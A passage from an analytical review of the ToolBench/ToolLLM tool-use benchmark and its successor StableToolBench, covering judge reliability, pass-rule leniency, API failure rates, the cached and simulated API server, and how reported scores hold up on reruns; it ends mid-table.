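- how few redundant calls it made, if both models used the same number of APIs

The win rate always compares a method with ChatGPT using ReAct, and ties count as half a win. ChatGPT with DFSDT won 56.9 percent of its comparisons and tied 14.7 percent, so its reported win rate is 64.3 percent. Since a pass automatically beats a fail, problems with the pass rate also affect the win rate. The win rate also gives extra credit for trying more APIs, which favours a search method like DFSDT.

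### How often the judge agreed with people

To check ChatGPT's judgments, Qin and colleagues sampled solutions to 300 test instructions from each of four setups: ChatGPT with ReAct, and ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 with DFSDT. People decided whether each DFSDT solution had passed, and ChatGPT agreed with them 87.1 percent of the time. People also chose between ChatGPT's ReAct and DFSDT solutions, and ChatGPT agreed with those choices 80.3 percent of the time.

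Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most solutions pass. The three setups had an average pass rate of about 67.5 percent. If the people passed the same share, two judges deciding at random at that rate would agree about 56 percent of the time (0.675² + 0.325²). Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, is then:

κ = (0.871 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.71

This agreement is respectable for an automatic judge, but less reassuring when the models are close. GPT-4 and ChatGPT differ by about six points with DFSDT, while the judge and the people disagreed on almost 13 percent of solutions. The ranking still holds if the disagreements go equally in both directions for every model. But the paper gives one figure for all three models, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT favored its own solutions or those of ToolLLaMA, which had learned from it. The check on win rates is even narrower,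 because both solutions in each pair came from ChatGPT.

If the annotators followed the same rules as ChatGPT, high agreement shows that ChatGPT applies those rules much as people do, but not that the tasks it marks as passed were completed.

Du and colleagues asked a simpler question, whether a solution resolved the request, and tested it on their own system's solutions to one group of instructions. GPT-4 agreed with people 96.5 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 only 73.9 percent, so they used GPT-4 as the judge. ToolEval's 87.1 percent agreement with people therefore may not hold for other systems and questions. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since Qin and colleagues were surprised that experts often disagreed about which of two solutions was better. One expert might prefer a quick answer from a few APIs, while another might prefer an answer that the model had checked against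 several.

### Scores in 2023

Before building the training set, the team compared DFSDT with ReAct, using ChatGPT as the model for both. Because DFSDT makes more calls, they added a fairer comparison in which they reran ReAct until it had cost as much as DFSDT and counted a pass if any attempt succeeded.

| Pass rate on | ReAct | Repeated ReAct at equal cost | DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 37.8% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
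| I2 | 40.6% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| I3 | 27.6% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 35.3% | 44.5% | 63.8% |

Repetition alone accounts for about 9 of the 28.5 points that DFSDT gains over ReAct. ToolLLM attributes the other 19 to the search covering more possibilities, which matters most for hard instructions, and the gap is indeed largest on I3. The pass rules could also explain them. A model that gives up after a few APIs fails, but it passes if it gives up after trying all of them without result. DFSDT pushes a model to try something different after every failure, so it can turn a fail into a pass without solving anything.

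The results of Du and colleagues fit this suspicion. They counted only solved tasks and used instructions they had checked by hand. The search raised GPT-3.5's score from 28.3 to 33.5 percent, a gain of 5 points, compared with 25 for ChatGPT in ToolLLM's main results. GPT-4 gained 9 points, compared with 14 in ToolLLM. Du and colleagues also used a stricter judge and ran the test later, so the pass rules may not explain the whole difference. The search seems to help, but probably much less than the original figures suggest.

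In the main experiment, every model received the oracle APIs, except in the row that names the retriever.

| Model | Pass rate, ReAct | Pass rate, DFSDT | Win rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| ToolLLaMA with retriever | not reported | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% | 46.3% |
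| Claude-2 | 6.8% | 22.6% | 43.5% |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All of these models are long out of date, and their scores matter now as a record of what the benchmark seemed to establish. ToolLLaMA had the most striking results. Qin and colleagues made it by doubling the context length of LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model, to 8,192 tokens and training it on the 126,486 solutions, which ChatGPT had written. With DFSDT, it came within two points of ChatGPT. It also did about as well on new tools as on familiar ones, with pass rates of 57.0, 61.0 and 62.0 percent on the three I1 groups. The team concluded that it could use an unfamiliar API from the documentation alone. On APIBench, a separate benchmark that grades by AST matching, it performed about as well as Gorilla, a model trained for that benchmark.

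Vicuna and Alpaca had been trained to follow general instructions but not to use tools. Their scores of zero suggest that they hardly ever produced a usable sequence of calls, since even a model that tries every API and gives up can earn a pass. The zeros are also evidence that ToolEval didn't pass answers indiscriminately. Claude-2 passed only 6.8 percent of instructions with ReAct, so either few instructions counted as unsolvable or Claude-2 seldom got as far as refusing. The 99.0 percent that Du and colleagues got with random APIs therefore shows how lenient the rule can be, but it doesn't tell us how inflated these scores are.

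ToolLLaMA had nearly tied with its teacher, GPT-3.5, but fell behind under the stricter scoring. Using the reference APIs and the search, ToolLLaMA solved 25.6 percent of the checked instructions, against 33.5 percent for GPT-3.5 and 38.9 percent for GPT-4. ToolLLaMA's drop from 66.7 percent combines the effects of a new rule, a new judge, a different selection of instructions and any changes to the APIs in the meantime. It can't be attributed to any one of these, but GPT-3.5 did better under the same conditions.

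### The API retriever

Users cannot be expected to know which of 16,464 APIs they need, so Qin and colleagues trained a retriever, a small model that converts the instruction and each API's documentation into embeddings and ranks the APIs by similarity. API-Bank's search tool also compares embeddings, but the model being tested writes the search keywords and can try again. ToolLLM's retriever uses the full instruction and passes the top five APIs to ToolLLaMA.

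For training, the team used the APIs that ChatGPT had marked as relevant to each instruction as positive examples and a few others as negative ones. They measured the ranking with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for relevant APIs near the top of the list. If rᵢ is 1 when the API in position i is relevant and 0 otherwise, the score for the first k positions is:

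DCG@k = r₁/log₂(2) + r₂/log₂(3) + … + rₖ/log₂(k + 1)

Dividing this by the highest possible value gives NDCG, which the paper reports on a scale from 0 to 100. If an instruction has one relevant API and the retriever puts it second, the score is 63. Over the first five positions, the trained retriever averaged 84.9, an OpenAI embedding model 45.4, and BM25, a standard method based on shared words, 17.0. The trained retriever had an advantage because its training and test instructions came from the same process. The choice of retriever also affected how many tasks ToolLLaMA finished, since its pass rate under Du and colleagues' rule fell from 22.9 to 8.5 percent when they replaced the trained retriever with OpenAI's embeddings.

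ToolLLaMA did slightly better with the retrieved APIs than with the oracle ones, at 67.3 percent against 66.7. Qin and colleagues explain that many oracle APIs have close substitutes on RapidAPI, some of them better, and that the retriever finds these. The claim that close substitutes are common is well supported. In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search a large set of retrieval tests for substitutes, and found at least one unlabelled equivalent for 67.9 percent of the individual requests. For example, five different tools could return the historical events of a given date, but the test accepted only one of them.

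Substitute APIs explain why retrieval need not hurt performance, but there is little evidence that it helps. The retriever version's overall lead is about 8 instructions out of 1,100, which looks like chance. It did better on three of the six groups and worse on the other three, ranging from 7 points ahead on I1-Inst. to 8.5 points behind on I2-Cat.

The pass rules could also favour the retriever. If it returns five irrelevant APIs, the judge may classify the instruction as unsolvable, and a refusal then passes. Under the scoring of Du and colleagues, which removes this loophole, the reference APIs instead scored higher, at 25.6 percent to the retriever's 22.9. That gap is also small enough to be chance. The retriever's five APIs seem to have been about as useful to ToolLLaMA as the reference APIs, which is still a good result for a search through sixteen thousand.

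### Breadth and the quality of the instructions

ToolBench's main advantage is its breadth. Qin and colleagues took its APIs from an existing marketplace, which gave them more than two hundred times as many as API-Bank has, across 49 categories. People had to write only 48 example requests. The APIs also respond in ways that a benchmark builder would be unlikely to invent, with odd formats, missing fields and unhelpful error messages. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), a study of how easily tool-using models fail, chose ToolBench for its diversity even though many of its APIs no longer worked.

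Some of this variety is clutter. *ToolGrad* (2025), which presents a method for generating tool-use data, reports that the collection includes APIs with names such as "test_v5" and "test_for_test". Poor documentation also harms the benchmark, because ChatGPT used the documentation to write the instructions and the tested models use it to make their calls.

The synthetic instructions are the more serious weakness. For *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had five people read 674 of the 1,100 test instructions. They found that 27.6 percent lacked necessary details, 21.5 percent combined unrelated requests, and 32.7 percent could not be solved with the APIs provided. They repaired what they could and still discarded 37.7 percent. Du and colleagues reviewed the whole test set themselves and kept only 632 instructions, or 57 percent, including 38 of the 100 in I3. The two teams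 used different criteria (Du and colleagues also removed requests that named a particular API), but both judged more than a third of the test unfit to use.

Many of these faults come from how ToolBench was made. ChatGPT was told to include details such as names, but it still wrote instructions like one asking for the filmography of "a famous actor". Other faults come from the prompt itself. The team told ChatGPT to combine several tools in each request and gave the request about the cat named after Kobe as an example, which helps explain why Iskander and colleagues found a request for details of all NBA players followed by one for a Chuck Norris joke. The team also told ChatGPT to make up parameter values, and Du and colleagues had to remove instructions with web addresses that do not exist. A live service has no record of an invented user or order, so even a correct call returns nothing,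 whereas the builder of a sandbox like API-Bank's can add that record to the database.

The strange combinations also make the multi-tool groups less demanding than they sound. A player list and a joke require two calls, but unlike in the dentist request, neither depends on the other's result. Qin and colleagues describe the connections between RapidAPI's tools as sparse. *ToolWeave* (2026), a method for generating training dialogues, provides some indirect evidence that this matters. Llama-3.1-70B reached 39.75 percent accuracy after training on invented APIs with explicit links between their parameters, and 37.38 percent after training on real APIs from RapidAPI. The difference is small, and the missing links are only one possible explanation.

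ToolBench's training data has similar problems. Iskander and colleagues used ChatGPT to check about 125,000 training examples against six criteria and found at least one error in 84.0 percent. On 50 examples that humans also judged, 89 percent of the errors ChatGPT flagged were real, and it caught 95 percent of all errors. Correcting for the check's mistakes gives an estimate of about 79 percent. Some of these errors are minor, because one criterion is whether the solution uses as few calls as possible, and a redundant lookup does little harm. But almost half of the examples were flagged for parameter values that did not match the instruction, and such examples teach a model to make up arguments.

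Their training experiment suggests how much this mattered. They trained LLaMA-7B on different parts of the data and tested it on the 420 instructions that had survived their review. With the 73,000 examples that the ToolLLM team had used for its published model, the pass rate was 45 percent. It was 54 percent when they used only 10,000 examples that had passed all their quality checks, and 35 percent with 10,000 chosen at random.

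Researchers were still using ToolBench in 2026. *ParaTool* (2026) stores knowledge of tools in a model's parameters instead of its prompt. It takes its training requests from ToolBench but replaces the original solutions with new ones generated by open models, keeping only those that a GPT-4o judge marked as solving the request.

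## What happened when ToolBench was run again

By early 2024, researchers had rerun part of ToolBench under its published settings and found lower scores. The team included Yujia Qin and Shihao Liang, who had helped build the original. *StableToolBench* opens with these results, then presents a more repeatable version of the benchmark. The team compared the old and new scores, scanned all 16,464 APIs to see which still worked, and checked whether ToolEval's judge was consistent.

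### The old scores and the new ones

The team tested GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA on I1-Inst., 200 instructions that each need a single tool. They ran each model with ReAct, which the paper labels CoT (chain of thought), and with DFSDT, a search that lets a model turn back from a failed path.

| Model and method | Reported pass rate | Reproduced pass rate | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
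| GPT-3.5, ReAct | 41.5% | 35.2% | 6.3 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5, DFSDT | 54.5% | 53.2% | 1.3 | 2% |
| ToolLLaMA, ReAct | 25.0% | 15.0% | 10.0 | 40% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0% | 34.0% | 23.0 | 40% |

The paper reports the first relative fall as 32.5 percent, but the two scores it lists give 15 percent. A reproduced score of 28.0 would produce the reported figure, so one of the numbers may come from a different run.

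With 200 tasks, the difference between two independent pass rates has a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. GPT-3.5's losses are within that margin, but ToolLLaMA's are larger. Both models had the same tasks and APIs, so if dead APIs were the whole reason the scores fell, GPT-3.5 should have lost more than it did.

A software fault may be part of the explanation. In September 2024, the *StableToolBench* team announced that it had found problems in the code that runs ToolLLaMA. On StableToolBench's solvable I1-Inst. tasks, ToolLLaMA with ReAct had scored 37.2 percent, against 55.9 for GPT-3.5. With corrected code for ToolLLaMA and a new judge for both models, the scores were 51.8 and 52.2. With DFSDT, ToolLLaMA went from 6.6 points behind GPT-3.5 to 0.7 ahead.

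The audit probably used the same faulty code, and if so, some of ToolLLaMA's fall has nothing to do with the APIs. But correcting the code raises the score by about seven points with DFSDT, which is too little to explain a loss of 23. ToolLLaMA may also handle errors worse than GPT-3.5 does, since it was trained only on successful solutions. The audit has no run that would separate these causes.

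### The scan of 16,464 APIs

For the scan, GPT-4 Turbo wrote calls to the APIs, and the team sent them with the access key that ToolBench gives its users. In total, 7,311 APIs worked, 8,095 were unavailable and 1,058 refused authorisation. The last two groups make up 55.6 percent of the total, which the paper's introduction gives as the share of tools whose status fluctuates.

However, 4,247 of the unavailable APIs had "parsing errors". The paper traces these to mistakes in processing ToolBench's local copy of the API documentation, so they are not evidence that a service had changed or shut down. Without them, the count is:

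(8,095 − 4,247) + 1,058 = 4,906 failures

4,906 / 16,464 ≈ 30%

The team names expired APIs, network problems and failed authentication as common causes of the failures it encountered. Its classification also has a category for any other error message.

Thirty percent is a conservative estimate because it counts every API with a parsing error as working. If we exclude those APIs, 4,906 of the remaining 12,217 failed, or 40 percent. The true share of services that were out of order probably lies between the two. The 55.6 percent figure still describes what a ToolBench user would have encountered at the time, since a call that fails because of bad local documentation is as useless to the model as a call to a dead server. But it doesn't measure endpoint drift, which is the change over time in whether a live API responds, what it requires and what it returns.

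The team sorted the responses by keyword, which adds some error in both directions. A response counts as unauthorised if it contains words such as "credential" or "unsubscribe", or an error message with the code 401 or 403. A news API that returned an article about teachers' credentials could be counted as unauthorised. A response counts as a success if it fits none of the failure categories, so an API that answered every request with an empty list would probably count as working.

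Some failures also came from the request rather than the API. A year later, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) called a fresh collection of RapidAPI's services and listed three reasons for failed calls: the language model had written an incorrect request, the local documentation no longer matched the API, or the API was temporarily down. Only the mismatch with the documentation is clearly drift. They tried each request up to three times, which helps tell a brief outage from a permanent one. The 2024 audit doesn't mention retries.

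Nobody ran the same scan in 2023. Qin and colleagues had removed APIs that failed their checks, but they used different requests and criteria, so the 30 percent is not necessarily the share of APIs that broke after they finished.

The audit contains a rough substitute for a 2023 scan. To build a store of recorded responses, the team took calls that Qin and colleagues had released with ToolBench's training data and discarded most of the failed ones, using nearly the same keywords as in the audit's own scan. Of the 58,105 recorded calls, 25,995 (45 percent) remained, compared with the 44 percent of APIs that worked in the scan.

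These percentages count different things. The recordings contain a model's own mistakes and may include many calls to the same API, while the scan gives each API one status. Still, the recordings suggest that calls to ToolBench's APIs were already failing very often in 2023. The scan is therefore good evidence that the APIs were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they had become less reliable.

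### A judge that changed its mind about the tasks

The team also examined the judge, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. They again had GPT-3.5 attempt the 200 I1-Inst. tasks, and repeated the experiment three times with each method. For each attempt, the judge decided whether the task was solvable and whether the answer solved it. The win rates compare each run with the first ReAct run.

| Run | Tasks called solvable | Tasks called unsolvable | Tasks called unsure | Answers called solved | Pass rate | Win rate |
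|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct 1 | 168 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| ReAct 2 | 165 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 31.5% | 46.5% |
| ReAct 3 | 151 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 37.5% | 53.0% |
| DFSDT 1 | 116 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| DFSDT 2 | 122 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| DFSDT 3 | 132 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 55.0% | 56.0% |

Whether a task is solvable depends on the request and the available tools, which were the same in all six runs. Yet the judge labeled at least 151 tasks solvable after every ReAct run and no more than 132 after any DFSDT run. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The record of failed calls may have influenced the judge, since DFSDT tends to try more APIs before stopping and so collects more error messages.

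According to the audit, ToolEval counts an unsolvable task as a pass whatever the model answers, which gives DFSDT a large advantage. On average, DFSDT passed about 33 more tasks than ReAct, a difference of 17 percentage points. With DFSDT, the judge labeled about 30 more tasks unsolvable but only about one more answer solved. Nearly all of the improvement on this group of tasks could therefore come from the judge labeling more of them unsolvable. Qin and colleagues had reported a 13-point advantage on this group and attributed it to DFSDT's search.

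The experiment shows that the pass rate could rise by half without any visible rise in the number of solved tasks. It doesn't show that the search is useless. Du and colleagues still found a small gain under their stricter scoring, and the judge in the audit was too weak to be trusted on individual answers, as a comparison with human verdicts in the same paper confirmed.

The judge marked only 8 to 11 percent of answers as solved, while pass rates ranged from 31.5 to 55 percent. In the first DFSDT run, at most 17 of the 101 tasks that passed had a solved answer. Passes without solved answers may also explain why GPT-3.5's score with DFSDT barely changed between the original run and the reproduction, since broken APIs can add passes as well as remove them. When the team later deliberately disabled tools and scored the results without automatic passes, performance did fall.

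The win rate was no steadier. Measured against the first ReAct run, ReAct scored from 46.5 to 53.0 percent and DFSDT from 48.0 to 56.0. The second DFSDT run in the audit, taken alone, would suggest that the search made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. The results table on ToolBench's project page, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, gives DFSDT a win rate of 60.5 percent on this group in 2023.

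### Which pass rule did ToolEval apply?

The audit's account of the pass rule differs from the rules in ToolLLM's appendix in three situations.

| Situation | ToolLLM's appendix | The audit's account |
|---|---|---|
| The task is unsolvable and the model makes up a success | Fail | Pass |
| The task is solvable, but the model tries every API and gets nothing useful | Pass | Fail, because the answer does not solve the task |
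| The judge cannot tell whether the answer solves a solvable task | Unsure, with a majority vote over at least four verdicts | Pass or fail at random |

The first difference matters most here because it determines whether every task labelled "unsolvable" counts as passed. *EcoAct* supports the audit's version, since its formula for the original pass rate also counts every unsolvable task as passed. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), which presents a way to train models on failed search branches, describes a different order for ToolEval's second version, in which the judge first checks whether the answer resolves the request and considers solvability only if it doesn't. An answer that resolves the request would then pass even if the judge would have called the task unsolvable.

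The audit's own numbers don't quite fit its rule either. In the first ReAct run, the judge labeled 23 tasks unsolvable and 9 unsure, and labeled 19 answers solved and 11 unsure. Even if none of these overlapped and every random choice came out as a pass, only 62 tasks could pass, but the reported pass rate of 33.0 percent means 66 did. In the second run, at most 61 tasks could pass, but the reported rate corresponds to 63.

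So a few passes must have come from somewhere else. They could have come from ToolLLM's allowance for a model that has tried every API, or from majority voting if the pass rate combines several verdicts and the table shows counts from only one. In the copy of the project page at Ecosyste.ms, the command for reproducing the pass rate specifies seven verdicts per answer. The mismatch is too small to affect the main finding, which is based on a difference of 30 unsolvable tasks between the methods.

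Repeated votes make a judge more consistent, but two judges can still disagree. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* reports a separate run of ToolBench in which two versions of GPT-3.5 judged every sample seven times. Of the two, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 tended to pass samples, while gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, the judge in the audit, tended to fail them. The paper concludes that absolute pass rates depend heavily on the judge's version, and suggests that changes in the APIs may have made some tasks unsolvable. Anyone comparing its scores with those of Qin and colleagues would have to allow for both problems, whose sizes are unknown.

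### The server and the marketplace

That separate run met another obstacle, because ToolBench's own server was offline at the time. The team used its own RapidAPI accounts instead.

Qin and colleagues had set up the server in August 2023 so that other researchers would not have to subscribe to the APIs themselves. A researcher filled out a form, received a key, and sent every call through the server, which passed it on to RapidAPI. A single fault in the server could therefore cut off access to all 16,464 APIs at once.

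In August 2024 the server moved to a new address, and the maintainers told users to download the latest code. On 2 September, a user, polkalian (2024), reported in *Get refused connecting to the toolbench server* that the server was rejecting connections. A maintainer replied the next day that it was running normally. The user tried a newly released address and got timeouts, then the original error again. The maintainer gave a third address and promised to keep it for a long time.

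Another user later reported the same trouble at the third address. The maintainer replied that very few tools were reporting errors and suggested testing an API that adds two numbers. The user fixed a formatting mistake in their request but then got an "Unsubscribed" error, which they called a familiar problem. They asked what caused it, and the thread ends there. A March 2025 copy of the instructions for *StableToolBench*, which can still send calls to the real APIs, listed yet another default address.

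The subscription error could appear even when an API was working, if ToolBench's shared account had lost access to it. The audit also used ToolBench's key, so some of the 1,058 APIs it classed as unauthorised may have been available to anyone with their own subscription.

In ToolBench, a model's call to a live API succeeded only if four things worked: ToolBench's server, its RapidAPI account, RapidAPI itself and the developer's own service. If each worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 81 percent of calls (0.95⁴) would get through. Real faults are less independent, but a benchmark that relies on other people's infrastructure is still exposed to failures in every part of it.

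The Finnish telecom company Nokia bought the RapidAPI marketplace from its American owner, Rapid, in November 2024 to help raise revenue from 4G and 5G networks, according to Reuters' *Nokia buys world's largest API hub to cash in on 5G* (2024). Nokia also took over Rapid's research and development unit and planned to connect telecom operators' networks to the hub. The sale doesn't show that any ToolBench API stopped working, since independent developers run the services behind the marketplace. But the benchmark now depended on a company whose stated reasons for the purchase did not include keeping thousands of small public APIs available to researchers.

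ToolBench's maintainers have not formally retired the project. According to Ecosyste.ms, they last changed its code on 21 May 2025, and the repository was still open a year later. By then, unresolved issues had risen from 126 in March 2025 to 161, though not all of these concern the server. Over the same period, the number of users who had starred the project grew from about 4,900 to 5,650, so people were still discovering ToolBench after development had stopped.

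### How fast do live tools change?

The audit is often useful as a warning, but it doesn't show how fast the APIs stopped working, because the data fit different rates. If the entire 30 percent failure rate had built up over six months, the APIs would have been failing at about 6 percent a month, since 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.69. If most of them had been failing from the beginning, as the recorded calls suggest, the rate could be close to zero.

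Later work on the same marketplace doesn't settle the question. In April 2024, Guo and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the audit, collected RapidAPI's tools again and ended up with data from about 7,500 APIs. That is less than half of the 16,464 in 2023, but it doesn't show how many of those had disappeared. The team started from the marketplace's current listings, not the old set, and removed responses that did not match the documentation, so their data could include new APIs and omit working ones with poor documentation. They attribute instability to developers' updates, changes in how the underlying services behave and fluctuating network connections, but don't measure how often each occurs.

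A proper measurement would take fairly little work. Researchers could write a few valid requests for each of several hundred APIs, check them by hand, and send the same requests every week for a year from an account with working subscriptions. They would have to retry failed calls before counting an API as down, and record changes in required parameters and response fields as well as outages. An API with a renamed response field would pass the audit's keyword test but could still make a model fail the task.

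## StableToolBench: cached responses, simulated APIs and a fixed task set

The audit of ToolBench found that its APIs often failed and that its judge was inconsistent about which tasks were solvable. The same team designed *StableToolBench* to fix both problems. It keeps ToolBench's requests and tools but puts a virtual server between the models and the APIs, so that every call gets some response. It also determines in advance which tasks are solvable and uses GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-3.5 as the judge.

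### One call through the virtual server

Suppose a model calls a weather API with the argument `city="Lisbon"`. The server handles the call like this:

1. It searches a cache of stored responses for an entry with the same category, tool, API name and arguments. If it finds one, the model gets the stored response.
2. If there is no such entry, the server tries the real API and passes on the response if the call succeeds.
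3. If the real API is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. It works from the API's documentation, the model's arguments and up to five real calls to the same API, which the server takes from the cache as examples.
4. The server stores the new response, whether real or simulated, so that the same call gets the same response next time.

The last step makes the simulation repeatable. GPT-4 Turbo might generate a temperature of 18 degrees for Lisbon today and 24 tomorrow, but once the server has stored 18, every later model that makes the same call gets 18. This works best within one research group, because two groups that download the same cache and test different models will add different entries and may end up with different responses to the same call.

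Storing all responses together also mixes simulated ones with real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark of travel planning for groups, writes simulated responses to a separate file. Its main cache therefore contains only real responses, and researchers can later send the calls that missed the cache to the real tools. This seems better because it takes almost no extra work and lets researchers see how much of a score depends on simulated responses.

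The cache key doesn't include what happened earlier in the task. If a model ran the same calendar search before and after moving an appointment, the server would return the same stored response both times. The simulator has the same limitation because its prompt doesn't include earlier calls from the task. This matters little for lookups, but the server can't support tasks in which one call changes what a later call should return. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of tool selection that uses a later version of the server, allows only read-only calls.

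### What the cache contains and how often it helps

On 12 February 2024 the cache held 164,980 responses. The team had filtered out about half of the original records because they showed signs of a failed call, but kept some less common error messages for realism. Of the responses in the cache, 28,388 (17 percent) came from ToolBench's training data and test runs. The other 136,592 came from the team's new experiments and could be real or simulated. The paper does not give the number of each.

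The next day, the team froze the cache and counted how many of each model's calls had a match in it, then repeated the count with two earlier versions.

| Model and method | ToolBench's records only | 151,152 entries | All 164,980 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613), ReAct | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (0613), DFSDT | 11.6% | 34.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 (0613), ReAct | 11.7% | 36.2% | 96.5% |
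| GPT-4 (0613), DFSDT | 11.7% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (1106), ReAct | 11.8% | 35.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (1106), DFSDT | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct | 11.6% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 11.8% | 34.5% | 77.8% |

Bracketed numbers identify versions of the same model. The first four rows are methods whose earlier runs were already in the cache, and the last four are newer models that the team treats as a test of coverage.

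The final 13,828 entries, 8 percent of the cache, raised the hit rate from about 35 percent to between 76 and 97 percent. Random additions could not do that, so these entries must closely match the calls that the tested models make on these tasks. They most likely came from earlier runs of the same or similar models. A hit rate of 97 percent therefore shows mainly that a model repeats its own calls when it is rerun. The newer models' hit rates are a better guide to how well the cache serves other models, but all of these models come from OpenAI, and the paper doesn't say whether their own earlier runs had added entries. A model with different habits could find far fewer matches. The team was unsure whether the cache would still work for future methods and planned to keep updating it slowly.

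A task with several calls is also less likely to be served entirely from the cache than a single call is. If a model makes five calls and each has an independent 76 percent chance of a match, all five come from the cache only about 25 percent of the time (0.76⁵). With a 97 percent chance per call, this rises to about 86 percent. A single miss can change the rest of the attempt, because the model chooses its next call after reading the response.

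### A simulator with instructions not to fail

StableToolBench prompts GPT-4 Turbo to leave the error field of every response empty and to write a response that is "effective and have practical content", in roughly 100 to 200 words. If the examples from the real API are mostly error messages, the simulator should use its judgment to write something useful. The sample call in the prompt goes to an API named `Checkhealth`, which presumably reports whether a logistics service is running. A simulator that follows these instructions would report that the service is running even if it had shut down permanently.

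These instructions remove most of the failures that a model would meet with real tools, such as timeouts, expired keys, empty results and very long responses. StableToolBench argues that the simulator doesn't need to imitate real tools exactly. If a user asks about today's weather, for example, it only has to return a reasonable temperature. This is a fair argument when the model has made the right call, because an invented temperature works as well as a real one for testing whether the model can choose an API, fill in its arguments and use the response.

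The simulator's reply is much less reliable when the model has made a wrong call. Suppose the model mixes up two numbers and asks for details of a flight that does not exist. A real service would return "not found", and the model could look for its mistake. The simulator has no list of flights and is instructed to provide practical content, so it will probably invent a departure time. The model then gives the user a complete answer, and a judge with no independent record of flights has little reason to reject it, so the benchmark can miss the error.

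To test realism, the team sampled 70 working APIs and showed three annotators each API's description with a real and a simulated response to the same call. The annotators judged which looked more like a real response, which followed the documented format better and which was more relevant. They chose the simulated response more often than the real one, and often called a tie. The team took this as evidence that simulated APIs behave much like real ones. But the annotators judged against the documentation, which the simulator also used to generate its responses, so any quirks of a real service counted against it. The sample also left out broken APIs, which are the ones the simulator mostly has to replace and for which it may have few good examples.

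Two smaller checks had similar limits. In the first, one person compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and found 90 percent reasonable, 6 percent unreasonable and 4 percent unclear. In the second, the team made five different calls to each of 60 simulated APIs, and only two APIs gave the same response more than once. This shows that the simulator's output depends on its input, though a real API might well return the same error for several bad calls.

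Later work handles calls with no match in the cache in different ways. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how well models recognise and correct their own errors, tries the cache, then the real API, then a simulator, as StableToolBench does, and uses GPT-4o as the simulator. In *Firefly* (2026), a system for generating training data, a language model compares the new call with the most similar cached calls. It returns the recorded response if the new call means the same as one of them, adapts the recorded responses if only a minor detail differs, and returns a tool error if the meaning differs from all of them. As a result, 78.9 percent of the responses were exact copies of real ones. This method would return an error for the flight with the wrong number, but also for a sensible call that nobody had recorded.

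Some evidence suggests that clean responses inflate scores only slightly. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use map services, ran 100 tasks with live tools and again with cached or simulated responses. The results were broadly similar, but several scores were a little higher with the cached or simulated responses, which the paper attributes to their being more complete and better formed. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), which covers travel tasks, also found no substantial effect. Each benchmark covers a single field and had working tools for comparison. The effect could be larger in StableToolBench, where thousands of APIs had no working original.

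### Disabling the tools on purpose

StableToolBench mainly tested stability by disabling working tools. It first did this without the virtual server, on the solvable tasks in I1-Inst. A random 10, 20 or 50 percent of the working tools returned a message that the API had given no useful information, and scores fell considerably.

The team then disabled the same tools with the virtual server in place, which sent every call to a disabled tool straight to the simulator. This time the test covered all six groups. The scores below are solvable pass rates, which leave out tasks the team had judged unsolvable.

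| Model and method | No tools disabled | 10% disabled | 20% disabled | 50% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613), ReAct | 49.1% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (0613), DFSDT | 68.1% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReAct | 60.8% | 62.8% | 64.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 73.2% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.2% |

Disabling half the tools raised the score by an average of 0.2 points across the eight combinations of model and method that the team tested. No combination's score changed by more than 1.9 points.

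The server protects scores from outages, partly by design, because it hides them from models. The more informative result is that models scored about the same when simulated responses replaced many of the real ones. But because models never encounter outages, the benchmark can no longer measure how well they handle them.

The simulator can also change. StableToolBench compared two versions of GPT-4 Turbo as the simulator, each at a high and a low temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Most scores moved by two or three points. GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT ranged from 73.2 to 77.3 percent and came first in all four setups. The paper describes this variation as acceptable. But the four-point range is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with DFSDT in any setup, so comparing models with similar scores would require using the same simulator for both.

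### Cutting 1,100 tasks to 765

*StableToolBench* decides once whether each task is solvable, whereas ToolEval decided again for every attempt. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each label all 1,100 requests as solvable or unsolvable. A request is unsolvable if it contains invalid information or lacks something essential, such as the name of the restaurant the user wants to reach. It is solvable if the available tools are enough.

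The paper requires "more than two" of the three models to agree, which literally means all three. The *StableToolBench* project page describes a majority vote, so two were probably enough.

| Group | Original tasks | Solvable tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (one tool) | 600 | 474 | 79% |
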